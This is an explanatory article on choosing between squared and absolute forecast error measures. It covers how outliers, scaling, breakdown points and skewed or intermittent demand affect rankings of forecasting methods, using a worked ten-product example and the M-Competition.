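# Squared or absolute forecast errors, and how to summarise them when outliers matter

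## Forecast errors and the measures that summarise them

A forecast is an estimate of a value that nobody has observed yet, such as next month's sales of a product or tomorrow's peak temperature. Most forecasting methods use a time series, or series, which is one quantity recorded over time. The forecast origin is the time of the last known value, and the horizon is the period after it that the forecast covers. Some forecasters issue a whole probability distribution, but many decisions require a single number, called a point forecast. Statisticians have argued for decades about how to score point forecasts, and no measure suits every case.

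The forecast error, written $e$, is the observed value minus the forecast. If a shop expected to sell 120 tonnes and sold 115, the error is −5 tonnes. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* stresses that "error" here means the part of an observation that the forecaster could not predict, not a mistake. It also distinguishes forecast errors from residuals, which are calculated from the data used to fit the model and so usually make it look more accurate than it is. Some books reverse the sign. *Error measures*, a chapter on demand forecasting, subtracts demand from the forecast, so a forecast of 10 against a demand of 8 gives an error of +2. The measures below are the same under either convention.

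A serious comparison of forecasting methods produces many errors. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, describe two ways to collect them. One is to forecast one, two, three and more steps ahead from a fixed origin, and the other is to keep moving the origin forward and forecast at the same horizon each time. A company with thousands of products repeats this for every product. Deciding which of two methods is better then requires reducing all these errors to one number per method.

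### Two choices

The average error helps detect bias, a tendency to forecast too high or too low, but it doesn't measure the size of the errors, because +5 and −5 average to zero. To measure size, the analyst removes the sign by taking the absolute value $\lvert e \rvert$ or by squaring. A summary operator, usually the arithmetic mean, then turns the many errors into one number. The median takes the middle error, or the average of the two middle errors when the number of errors is even. The geometric mean multiplies all $n$ errors and takes the $n$-th root. A quantile is the size below which a chosen share of the errors falls, so the median is the 50% quantile.

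*Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (Botchkarev, 2018) sorts more than 40 measures by these two choices and a third, how to normalise the errors, which matters when series differ in scale. The common measures without normalisation fit in a small table.

| Summary operator | Absolute errors | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | MAE $= \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lvert e_t \rvert$ | MSE $= \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2$, and RMSE $= \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$ |
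| Median | MdAE $= \text{median}(\lvert e_t \rvert)$ | RMdSE $= \sqrt{\text{median}(e_t^2)}$ |
| Geometric mean | GMAE $= \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \lvert e_t \rvert\right)^{1/n}$ | GRMSE $= \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2\right)^{1/(2n)}$ |

The names mostly describe how the measures are calculated. MAE is the mean absolute error, MdAE is the median absolute error, and RMdSE is the root median squared error. The square root in RMSE restores the original units. For costs in dollars, the MSE is in "squared dollars", as Botchkarev notes, and taking the square root converts it back to dollars.

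Squaring makes a real difference only in the top row, where the errors are summarised by an arithmetic mean. It doesn't change the order of the absolute errors, so the middle error stays in the middle, and the root then undoes the square. MdAE and RMdSE are therefore identical for an odd number of errors and nearly identical for an even number (if the two middle errors are 2 and 4, MdAE is 3 and RMdSE is about 3.16). The two geometric measures are always equal, as Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*.

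In four surveys of forecasting practice that Botchkarev collected, the share favouring MSE or RMSE fell from 34% in 1982 to 9% in 2007, while the share favouring MAE rose from 18% to 36%. The surveys used different methods and asked different groups, so only the rough trend is meaningful. MSE, RMSE and MAE all use the arithmetic mean, as does the mean absolute percentage error, the most favoured measure in the last three surveys.

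### Ten series and two methods

Suppose a firm sells ten products in similar volumes and tries two methods of forecasting next month's sales. Method A misses by 2 tonnes on nine products and by 20 tonnes on the tenth. Method B misses by 4 tonnes on all ten.

For A, the absolute errors add up to 38, so the MAE is 3.8. The squared errors add up to 436, of which the tenth series contributes 400, so the MSE is 43.6 and the RMSE is 6.60. The median absolute error is 2. The product of the ten absolute errors is 10,240, so their geometric mean, the tenth root, is 2.52. B's errors are all the same size, so its MAE, RMSE, median and geometric mean all equal that size.

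| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 3.8 | 4 | A |
| RMSE | 6.60 | 4 | B |
| MdAE | 2 | 4 | A |
| GMAE | 2.52 | 4 | A |

Method B ranks first on RMSE, and method A ranks first on the other three measures. The arithmetic is correct in every row, but I don't expect more of it to settle which method the firm should use, because that depends on how a 20-tonne error would affect the firm.

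A's lead on MAE is also narrow. If its large miss were 23 tonnes instead of 20, its MAE would rise to 4.1 and B would win on that measure too. A's median would stay at 2, and its geometric mean would rise only slightly, to 2.55.

RMSE can never be smaller than MAE on the same errors, as *Daily Emergency Call Volume Forecasting using Univariate and Multivariate TimeGPT* (2026) notes. The two are equal only when all the errors have the same size, as B's do. A wide gap, like the one between A's RMSE of 6.60 and MAE of 3.8, is a sign that the errors differ in size.

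### Series on different scales

The firm's ten products share a scale, but most collections of series don't. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (2022), the journal version of the guide, gives the example of an MAE of 10, which is presumably quite good for a series that averages 1,000 and very bad for one that averages 1. If an analyst pools raw errors from both, the large series determines the result. That may suit a business whose large series are the ones that matter, but it is a poor basis for general claims about methods. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) cites Chatfield's re-examination of the M-Competition, a large contest between forecasting methods in which five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings and the other 996 had little influence.

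There are three common ways to take the scale out before pooling. A percentage error divides the error by the observed value $y_t$:

$$p_t = \frac{100\, e_t}{y_t}$$

The percentage error is easy to explain to a manager, but it is undefined when the actual value $y_t$ is zero and becomes enormous when $y_t$ is close to zero. It is also lopsided for sales, which can't be negative, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage.

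A relative error divides by the error $e_t^b$ that a benchmark method made on the same observation:

$$r_t = \frac{e_t}{e_t^b}$$

The benchmark is usually the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value (or, for seasonal data, the value from one season ago). In Armstrong and Collopy's example, the method forecasts 120, the naive forecast is 105 and the actual value is 115. The method's absolute error is 5 and the benchmark's is 10, so the relative absolute error is 0.50. Dividing by the benchmark's error controls for difficulty as well as scale, since a series that jumps about is hard for the benchmark too. But when the benchmark is almost exactly right, the ratio can become very large. A relative error measure summarises the errors before dividing, for example by taking the method's MAE over the benchmark's MAE. This is safer, but only if there are several forecasts per series.

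A scaled error divides by the typical past error of the naive forecast on that series, computed from the $T$ observations before the forecast origin:

$$q_t = \frac{e_t}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \lvert y_i - y_{i-1} \rvert}$$

The mean of $\lvert q_t \rvert$ is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which Hyndman and Koehler proposed. A value of 2 means that the errors are on average about twice as large as the naive method's past one-step errors. They tried a range of measures on three ordinary series (one from a later M-Competition, monthly stock returns for Disney, and sales of a lubricant), and only MASE avoided infinite and undefined values on all three. It fails only if the past values never change. The squared counterpart is the root mean squared scaled error:

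$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} e_t^2}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of forecast periods. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) computes one RMSSE per series and then averages across series, as has become common. This applies two summary operators in succession, and they need not be the same.

Measures with the same name can have different denominators, so it helps to read the formula before comparing two published values. For monthly series, *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) divides by past changes from the same month a year earlier, which is sensible for seasonal data. The emergency-call paper also reports a "MASE", but its denominator is a baseline's MAE over the same forecasts, which makes it a relative error measure in the sense above. For forecasts many steps ahead,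 dividing by one-step errors tends to give values well above 1, because forecasting one step ahead is easier.

### Three things called outliers

People use "outlier" for at least three different things in this area, and they call for different responses.

An outlying observation is a value so far from the rest of the data that one suspects a different mechanism produced it, according to a classical definition by Hawkins quoted in *A review on outlier/anomaly detection in time series data* (Blázquez-García, Conde and colleagues, 2020). Such an observation may be a sensor fault the analyst wants to delete or a fraud the analyst is looking for. An outlier error is a forecast error far larger than most others in the comparison, whatever its cause. An outlier series is a series on which a method's errors, in whatever units the comparison uses, are far larger than on most other series.

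It's easy to see why these run together. Many detection methods flag an observation when it falls too far from its predicted value, and for those methods an outlying observation simply is a large forecast error. In the ten-series example there is one forecast per series, so A's miss of 20 is an outlier error and makes the tenth series an outlier series at the same time. (For A, that is. The tenth series is nothing special for B.) But each can occur alone:

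- **An outlying observation.** A product that normally sells 100 tonnes sells 900 during a promotion. The forecaster knew about the promotion and forecast 895. The observation is extreme and the error is 5.
- **An outlier error.** The firm plans a promotion on all ten products and cancels it at the last minute. Each product sells its usual 100 tonnes against a forecast of 900. The observations are ordinary and the errors are −800. If that happens once in several years of forecasts, and to every product alike, no series stands out from the others.
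- **An outlier series.** A method misses by 5 tonnes on every product, and the firm compares relative errors. The naive forecast missed by 10 tonnes on nine products and by 0.05 on the tenth, whose sales hardly moved. The relative absolute error is 0.50 on nine series and 100 on the tenth, though neither the sales nor the method's error in tonnes was unusual there.

In the last case the mean relative absolute error is 10.45, which makes the method look about ten times worse than the naive forecast, even though it beat the naive forecast on nine products out of ten. The median, 0.50, reflects those nine results. Scaling was supposed to stop one series from dominating the mean, but here it caused one to dominate.

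### A rule for choosing

Hewamalage and colleagues base the choice of measure on what the user needs. If the outliers are of interest and a good method must capture them, they recommend squared errors summarised with a mean. If the comparison should be robust to outliers, they recommend summarising the errors with the median, another quantile, or the geometric mean instead of the mean. For the firm with ten products, the first case leads to RMSE and method B, and the second to MdAE or GMAE and method A.

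This rule seems right as a first approximation, and it rightly starts from the user's needs rather than the formula, but two parts of it are imprecise. The first is the phrase "another quantile". *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) reports the 95% quantile of the absolute errors because it reacts to very large errors, and calls it an "extremes metric". *Comparative review of hybrid forecasting models for short-term prediction* (2026) also uses it to describe extreme misses, in forecasts of the heating load of buildings. On the ten series, A's 95% quantile is 20, or 11.9 if the software interpolates between the two largest errors, against 4 for B, so this quantile favours B, as RMSE does. A quantile resists outliers only if it is low enough that they lie above it. The journal version of the rule drops the phrase and names only the median and the geometric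 mean.

The rule is also imprecise about MAE, which combines absolute errors with a mean and so fits neither half of the preprint's wording. The journal version adds that robustness calls for absolute rather than squared errors, and its checklist marks MAE as suitable for data with outliers and RMSE as unsuitable. But three more tonnes of error on a single product reversed the MAE ranking of A and B, while no increase in that error would have changed their ranking by the median.

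## How much weight a large error gets, and how to find the errors that dominate

The tenth product accounts for 20 of the 38 tonnes in method A's total absolute error (53%) and 400 of the 436 in its total squared error (92%). An error ten times as large as another adds ten times as much to the total absolute error and a hundred times as much to the total squared error. Method B's error is 4 tonnes for every product, so each product accounts for 10% of both of its totals.

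EUMeTrain's *Mean Absolute Error (MAE) and Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)*, a training page for weather forecasters, describes MAE as a score that weights all individual differences equally. That is true of each tonne of error, but not of each forecast. Under MAE, one more tonne raises the score by $1/n$ wherever it falls. For the other measures the effect depends on how large the error already is, as the derivatives with respect to a single error show:

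$$\frac{\partial\,\text{MAE}}{\partial \lvert e_i \rvert} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{RMSE}}{\partial \lvert e_i \rvert} = \frac{\lvert e_i \rvert}{n \cdot \text{RMSE}}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{GMAE}}{\partial \lvert e_i \rvert} = \frac{\text{GMAE}}{n \lvert e_i \rvert}$$

For method A these rates, per extra tonne of error, are:

| Measure | Tenth product | Any other product |
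|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| RMSE | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| MdAE | 0 | 0 |
| GMAE | 0.013 | 0.126 |

Cutting a tonne from method A's large miss lowers its RMSE ten times as much as cutting a tonne from a small one. The geometric mean reverses this ratio. The median has a rate of zero in both columns because the other 2-tonne errors keep the middle value unchanged, so it is a poor guide for tuning. Armstrong and Collopy found medians of little value for this reason when developing rules for combining forecasts.

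### What happens as one error grows

Call A's miss on the tenth product $M$ and leave the other nine errors at 2 tonnes. Then

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{18 + M}{10}, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{36 + M^2}{10}}, \qquad \text{GMAE} = \left(512\,M\right)^{1/10}$$

Once $M$ is large, the other errors hardly matter. With $n$ errors, MAE grows like $M/n$, RMSE like $M/\sqrt{n}$, and the geometric mean like $M^{1/n}$.

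| A's miss on the tenth product | MAE | RMSE | GMAE | MdAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes | 3.8 | 6.60 | 2.52 | 2 |
| 200 tonnes | 21.8 | 63.3 | 3.17 | 2 |
| 2,000 tonnes | 201.8 | 632.5 | 3.99 | 2 |

The ratio of $M/\sqrt{n}$ to $M/n$ grows with the number of errors. With 1,000 errors, a single error that is large enough adds about 32 times as much to RMSE as to MAE.

These formulas also give how large the miss must be for B to beat A. B has the lower RMSE once the miss exceeds 11.1 tonnes, the lower MAE once it exceeds 22 tonnes, and the lower geometric mean once it exceeds 2,048 tonnes.

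The geometric mean is too sensitive to very small errors. If one of A's 2-tonne errors shrank to 2 kilograms, its geometric mean would fall by half, from 2.52 to 1.26, while its MAE would fall only from 3.8 to 3.6. A single perfect forecast makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other errors are. An analyst who uses it to limit the influence of large errors should therefore check the smallest errors too.

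### Breakdown points

Statisticians measure resistance to outliers with the breakdown point. For a summary of forecast errors, this is the smallest share of the errors that can make the summary arbitrarily large by growing without limit. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the simple finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s.

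A single large enough error can make an arithmetic mean arbitrarily large. One error is a fraction $1/n$ of the sample, which tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the mean's breakdown point is usually given as zero. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that no estimator can do worse. Taking absolute values instead of squaring the errors doesn't change this, so MAE has the same breakdown point as RMSE and isn't robust, although it is less sensitive to large errors.

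The median's breakdown point is one half. If A missed by 20 tonnes on four products instead of one, its median error would still be 2. With five such misses, the two middle errors would be 2 and 20, and the median would jump to 11. Some authors count the largest share of outliers that the summary can withstand instead of the smallest share that breaks it, so *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) gives 0.4 for the median of ten values. The two conventions differ by one error, so the shares converge as the number of errors grows.

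The $q$-quantile of the absolute errors breaks down when more than a share $1-q$ of the errors are large, which is 25% for the 75% quantile and 5% for the 95% quantile. *When large n is not enough* (2015) gives the general breakdown point as the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, because it also counts contamination that pulls the quantile down to zero. For large errors only $1-q$ matters. By that standard the 25% quantile is extremely resistant, but that is not a reason to use it, since a method could fail badly on 70% of the products and still score well.

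In small comparisons, whether a quantile breaks down can depend on the software. One large miss in ten is exactly 10% of the errors, so A's 90% quantile is a borderline case. A program that reports the ninth smallest error gives 2, however large the miss is. A program that interpolates between the ninth and tenth gives 3.8, which happens to equal A's MAE. If the miss grows, both rise by the same amount.

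The breakdown point shows whether one error can push a summary without limit, but not how fast the summary grows with that error. The geometric mean has a breakdown point of zero, like MAE and RMSE, yet A's miss has to reach two thousand tonnes before it changes the ranking. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the geometric mean for robustness, which is reasonable if robustness means slow growth, but not if it means a breakdown point above zero.

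MAE's reputation for robustness comes mostly from its use in fitting estimates to data, not in summarising forecast errors. Hodson (2022), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, traces that reputation to a footnote that Eddington added to a 1920 paper by Fisher. Fisher had shown that minimising squared errors is theoretically best when errors are normal. Eddington remarked that minimising absolute errors often works better in practice, because real observations include outliers.

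Suppose a forecaster fits a single number to the past values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. The median, 3, has the lowest MAE, and it would still be 3 if the last value were 1,000. The fitted number is robust to this change, but the MAE that a comparison of methods would report rises from 20.2 to 200.2. Davydenko and Fildes (2016) explain in *Forecast Error Measures* that absolute errors have a skewed distribution with a heavy right tail, so their mean isn't a robust summary.

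### Where squaring makes no difference

The match between MdAE and RMdSE extends to other quantiles. Because squaring preserves the order of the absolute errors, any quantile $Q_q$ that picks out a single error satisfies

$$\sqrt{Q_q(e^2)} = Q_q(\lvert e \rvert)$$

The two geometric measures are equal because squaring doubles logarithms:

$$\sqrt{\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln e_i^2\right)} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\ln \lvert e_i \rvert\right) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \lvert e_i \rvert\right)$$

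The left side is GRMSE and the right side is GMAE.

In 1992 the *International Journal of Forecasting* published two papers on error measures, with commentaries. Armstrong and Collopy favoured relative absolute errors, with a geometric mean as one way to summarise them, and Fildes favoured a geometric mean of squared errors relative to a benchmark's. Hyndman and Koehler later pointed out in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that the two geometric measures are the same, which even specialists had overlooked.

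The first of two exceptions is a quantile that averages or interpolates between neighbouring errors. For a median the discrepancy is usually tiny, but it can still reverse a close ranking. If one method's middle errors are 2 and 4 and another's are both 3.1, the first has the lower MdAE but the second has the lower RMdSE. The discrepancy can be large near the top of the distribution, where neighbouring errors are far apart. A's interpolated 95% quantile is 11.9 tonnes from absolute errors and 14.9 from squared errors.

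The other exception is a comparison that summarises errors in two steps. If an analyst computes an RMSE for each series and then takes the median across series, one bad month can still dominate its own series' RMSE, because RMSE averages squared errors.

### What the gap between RMSE and MAE measures

The variance of any set of numbers is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. Applied to the absolute errors, this gives

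$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{Var}(\lvert e \rvert)$$

where the variance divides by $n$, not $n-1$. For method A, 43.6 = 14.44 + 29.16. For method B, 16 = 16 + 0. Method A has the smaller average error, and it loses on RMSE entirely because its errors are uneven.

Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, uses this identity to explain why a few outliers affect RMSE more than MAE in ocean forecasting. He also suggests plotting MAE on one axis and the standard deviation of the absolute errors on the other. By Pythagoras, a point's distance from the origin is then its RMSE. Method A sits at (3.8, 5.4) and method B at (4, 0), so the graph shows that they have similar MAEs but very different spreads.

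The identity also explains why RMSE is never smaller than MAE, since a variance can't be negative. RMSE has an upper bound too. The square of a sum of non-negative numbers is at least the sum of their squares, so $\sum e_i^2 \le (\sum \lvert e_i \rvert)^2$. Dividing by $n$ and taking the root gives

$$\text{MAE} \le \text{RMSE} \le \sqrt{n} \cdot \text{MAE}$$

RMSE reaches the upper bound only when all but one of the errors are zero. If method A had forecast nine products perfectly and missed by 38 tonnes on the tenth, its MAE would still be 3.8, but its RMSE would be 12.0.

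Dividing RMSE by MAE gives a quick check on whether a few errors dominate.

| Errors | RMSE/MAE |
|---|---|
| All the same size (method B) | 1 |
| Uniform, centred on zero | 1.15 |
| Normal, centred on zero | 1.25 |
| Laplace, centred on zero | 1.41 |
| Method A | 1.74 |
| One non-zero error out of ten | 3.16 |

*Root mean square error or mean absolute error?* (2022) derives the statistical properties of both measures for symmetric errors centred on zero, and tests them on common distributions, a benchmark time series and real forecast errors. It finds that the ratio of the two can show whether errors come from a distribution with light, normal or heavy tails. The Laplace distribution, for example, has heavier tails and a sharper peak than the normal.

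Mixing series of different scales also raises the ratio, so a high ratio doesn't prove that any single series has heavy tails. Suppose nine series have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and a tenth has normal errors with a standard deviation of 10. Each series alone has a ratio of about 1.25, but the pooled ratio is 2.18. Computing the ratio within each series as well helps identify the cause. If only the pooled ratio is high, the cause is probably scale. A single series can also mix scales if the spread of its errors changes over time, which Hodson notes is typical of models that predict streamflow from rainfall.

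A low ratio doesn't prove that the forecasts are good, either. Suppose all of A's errors have the same sign, and a new bias then adds 50 tonnes to each. The errors become 52 tonnes on nine products and 70 on the tenth, and the ratio drops to 1.005, although the forecasts are far worse. The ratio also varies by chance when there are few errors, and you can't tell from it which series is responsible.

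### Finding the series that dominate

To find the errors that dominate, the analyst can list each series' share of a method's total error, in both absolute and squared terms, and sort from largest to smallest. An equal share, $1/n$, is too strict a standard for the largest error. Among ten independent normal errors, the largest supplies on average roughly a quarter of the total absolute error and close to 40% of the total squared error. A's largest error supplies 53% and 92%, well above those averages.

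With thousands of series, one number can summarise the shares, the reciprocal of the sum of their squares. Economists use the same calculation to count the effective number of firms in a market. If all shares are equal, the result is the number of series. For A it is 3.3 with absolute errors and 1.2 with squared errors, so A's RMSE mostly reflects the errors on one product.

Shares of the total can mislead about the ranking, though, because the ranking depends on the difference between methods. Suppose the firm adds an eleventh product on which both methods miss by 500 tonnes. That product would supply 93% of A's total absolute error and have no effect on which method wins. It would make the methods look almost equal in relative terms, with A's MAE 0.4% below B's instead of 5%. So the analyst should also list the difference between the two methods on each series:

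| A's error minus B's | Each of the first nine products | Tenth product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | −2 | +16 | −2 |
| Squared | −12 | +384 | +276 |

The next step is to remove one series at a time from both methods and recompute the measures. B's scores stay at 4 whichever product the analyst removes, and A's change as follows:

| Product removed | A's MAE | A's RMSE | A's MdAE |
|---|---|---|---|
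| None | 3.8 | 6.60 | 2 |
| The tenth | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Any other | 4 | 6.93 | 2 |

Without the tenth product, A beats B on RMSE too, so B's win on that measure depends on one product. A's win on MAE is also fragile, because removing any one of the nine products that A forecasts well makes the two methods tie (last row). Only the ranking by the median stays the same whichever product is removed.

Removing one series at a time can miss a problem when several have large errors. If A had missed by 20 tonnes on two products, removing either would still leave its RMSE at 6.93, and B's lead would look secure. Removing both would bring it down to 2. It is safer to remove the series with the largest differences in growing groups, first one, then two, then five, and note how many removals it takes to reverse the ranking. A ranking that reverses after removing two series out of 1,000 should worry the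 analyst much more than one that reverses after removing 200.

These removals are only for diagnosis. Whether to leave the series out of the final comparison depends on why the errors are large.

### Finding the cause

Five causes account for most cases, and each leaves a different trace.

| Cause | What the analyst sees | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Units or scale | The series has large values, and its errors are ordinary relative to them | Divide by the naive forecast's typical past error and see whether the share falls |
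| Recording mistake | A value is wrong by a factor of 10 or 1,000, or a missing value appears as zero | Compare it with the original record |
| Tiny denominator | The raw error is ordinary, and the percentage, relative or scaled error is enormous | List the smallest denominators |
| One-off shock | Many methods, including the naive forecast, miss at the same date | Look for a known event |
| Real heavy tail | Large misses recur on different dates with no common fault | Collect forecasts from more origins |

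A quick first check on a large error is to see how another method did on the same series. B missed the tenth product by only 4 tonnes, so a mistake in the recorded sales is unlikely to explain A's miss of 20, because a false sales figure would normally hurt both methods. The fault more likely lies in A or in the data that went into it. Some failures of this kind are systematic. Hewamalage and colleagues show examples of machine-learning models that forecast a steadily rising series poorly because, without suitable preprocessing, they can barely predict values outside the range of their training data. Such a model will fail on every series that grows beyond that range.

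Recording mistakes occur in careful work too. An associate of Armstrong and Collopy used different software to recalculate the results of their study of error measures, and found one data entry error and one procedural error. A mistake in a series' history can also make its scaled errors too small. Suppose a product sells about 100 tonnes a month and typically changes by 5 from one month to the next, and someone enters one of its 25 past values in kilograms. The average past change rises from 5 to about 8,330. A later error of 5 tonnes then has a scaled error of 0.0006 instead of 1, so the product has almost no effect on the comparison. Very large denominators are therefore worth checking, as well as very small ones.

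Tiny denominators are common enough to expect. Armstrong and Collopy computed relative absolute errors for 191 series from the M-Competition, and between 1.7% and 3.3% of these errors exceeded 10, depending on the data and the horizon. Adding up the errors over the whole horizon before dividing cut this to 0.3% for annual series and 0.6% for quarterly ones. Davydenko and Fildes often found percentage errors above 100% in monthly forecasts for 412 series from a maker of consumer goods. Many arose only because sales were low, and the forecast errors behind them weren't necessarily harmful. They also warn that scaled errors become very large when the naive forecast's past error is small, which is most likely in short series.

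Shocks and heavy tails are harder to tell apart, because both produce real misses. In a commentary printed with Armstrong and Collopy's *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992), Taylor, a finance researcher, writes that occasional dramatic changes in market prices would produce outliers in any comparison of price forecasts, and that excluding them would be dubious because they have important practical consequences. With a single 20-tonne miss in ten forecasts, the firm can't know whether it has seen a one-off shock or a method that fails on one product in ten. Few people would object to correcting a typing error, but how to treat a real miss depends on how much it costs the firm.

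### The M-Competition

In the M-Competition of 1982, five of the 1,001 series decided the ranking of methods by RMSE. Zellner (1986), in *A tale of forecasting 1001 series*, concluded that the Bayesian method, which combines prior beliefs with the data, was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. According to Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, Chatfield re-examined the results two years later and showed that this conclusion resulted from large errors in those five series.

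Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and Loss Functions*, found the same pattern. Good performance on MSE came solely from a small number of the 1,001 series, because the series differed so much in magnitude. In the 1992 commentaries, Chatfield concluded that forecasters should disregard the competition's MSE results. He did not object to using MSE for a single series, only to averaging raw MSEs across series. His test for any alternative was that multiplying all the numbers in one series by a constant, for example by expressing its sales in pounds rather than dollars, should not affect the overall comparison.

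MAE fails Chatfield's test too, so this case isn't evidence against squaring alone. The imbalance came from the series' different scales, and squaring made it worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 996 series have errors of about 1 and five have errors of about 1,000. The five account for 99.98% of the total squared error, but they also account for 83% of the total absolute error, so they would still have dominated the ranking under MAE. Dividing each series' errors by its own scale would have removed the problem for both measures, provided the errors weren't also unusually large for that scale.

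The same difficulty affects a later result that critics of RMSE could cite. Armstrong and Collopy ranked forecasting methods on several subsamples of M-Competition series and checked how well the rankings agreed. The average rank correlation between subsamples was 0.20 for RMSE, against 0.40 to 0.70 for the other five measures. RMSE was the only one of the six that squared the errors, but it was also the only one that depended on the units of the series, so the test can't show how much of its poor result came from squaring.

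A fair test of squaring would first divide each series' errors to put them on a common scale, then compute both means from the scaled errors. The ten-product example needs no scaling because the products sell in similar volumes, so the disagreement between MAE and RMSE there comes from squaring alone.

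## Choosing squared or absolute errors for a forecast

Forecasters who know how they will be scored can adjust their forecasts to suit the measure. For most uncertain quantities, the forecast that minimises expected squared error differs from the one that minimises expected absolute error. Two forecasters with the same beliefs about next month's sales can therefore report different numbers, and each can score better under a different measure.

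### The target of each measure

Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about next month's sales $Y$ form a probability distribution with mean $\mu$, and the forecaster must report a single number $x$. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$E\left[(Y-x)^2\right] = \text{Var}(Y) + (\mu - x)^2$$

The variance is the same whatever the forecaster reports, so the best report is the mean, $x = \mu$.

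For absolute errors, imagine raising the forecast by a small amount. The error grows by that amount if sales turn out below the forecast, and shrinks by the same amount if they turn out above it. The expected absolute error therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,E\lvert Y-x\rvert = P(Y<x) - P(Y>x)$$

Raising the forecast helps until the two probabilities are equal, which happens at the median.

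A measure's target is the feature of the distribution that gives the best expected score when used as the forecast. The target is the mean for MSE and the median for MAE. Dividing all of a series' errors by the same past scale, as MASE does, doesn't change the target.

The target for the median absolute error is the midpoint of the shortest interval that holds half the probability. This is because the median absolute error of a forecast $x$ is the distance $r$ at which the interval from $x-r$ to $x+r$ holds half the probability, so the shortest such interval gives the smallest error. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, proved the equivalent result for a sample, where the interval has to cover just over half of the observations. If a product's past sales were 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 tonnes, the mean is 6 and the median is 4. The shortest interval covering three of the five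 values runs from 0 to 4, so the target is 2. Rousseeuw compares this midpoint with an older estimator, the "shorth", which is the mean of the observations in the shortest half (here 1.67).

All three targets coincide when a distribution is symmetric with a single peak, but they differ when it is skewed. For example, an exponential distribution with mean 1 has many small values and a few large ones, and its median is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Its density decreases from zero, so the shortest interval containing half the probability runs from 0 to 0.693, with midpoint 0.347. For a forecast $x$, the expected squared error is $1 + (1-x)^2$ and the expected absolute error is $x - 1 + 2e^{-x}$. The median absolute error is $\ln 2 - x$ for $x$ up to the midpoint and $\sinh^{-1}(e^x/4)$ beyond it.

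| Forecast | MSE | MAE | MdAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | **1.000** | 0.736 | 0.636 |
| 0.693 (median) | 1.094 | **0.693** | 0.481 |
| 0.347 (midpoint of shortest half) | 1.427 | 0.761 | **0.347** |

Each forecast has the lowest error in one column. All three come from a forecaster who knows the distribution perfectly, so the differences don't reflect skill. The midpoint is also a strange number to plan with, since sales would exceed it 71% of the time. I can think of few decisions that call for it, but ranking methods by MdAE on skewed data favours forecasts this low.

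A simulation in Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) shows how badly absolute error can mislead when it is used to compare forecasts of a mean. The forecasts are for a volatile daily asset value that averages about 1. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the value and reports the true mean for each day. An "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97 for the statistician.

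The statistician reported means, but the median minimises expected absolute error, so the measure isn't at fault here. When Gneiting adds a forecaster who has the same knowledge as the statistician but reports each day's median, that forecaster's mean absolute error is 0.86, well below the pessimist's. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should either disclose the measure in advance or ask for a specific feature, such as the mean or a quantile, because forecasters asked only for a "best prediction" have to guess what is wanted.

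### Demand that is often zero

Spare parts and slow-selling groceries often go unsold for days, a pattern forecasters call intermittent demand. Suppose a product's daily demand is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 units otherwise, so its mean is 4 units.

| Forecast | MSE | MAE | MdAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | **4.0** | **0** |
| 4 | **24** | 4.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 60 | 6.0 | 10 |

A forecast of zero minimises both MAE and MdAE, but a shop that stocked the product to match it would never sell any. MSE is lowest for a forecast of 4 units a day. Demand is never 4, but this forecast is useful because it gives the right total, about 40 units over ten days.

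If demand is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 otherwise, the expected absolute error of a forecast $x$ between 0 and 10 is $4 + 0.2x$. This is a straight line, so the best forecast is at one end, in this case 0. If the probability of zero demand fell from 0.51 to 0.49, the forecast with the lowest MAE would jump from 0 to 10, while the mean would only move from 4.9 to 5.1. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) credits Kolassa's 2016 work with the general argument that MAE and MASE are unsuitable for this kind of demand. When demand is highly intermittent, a flat forecast of zero frequently has the lowest MAE.

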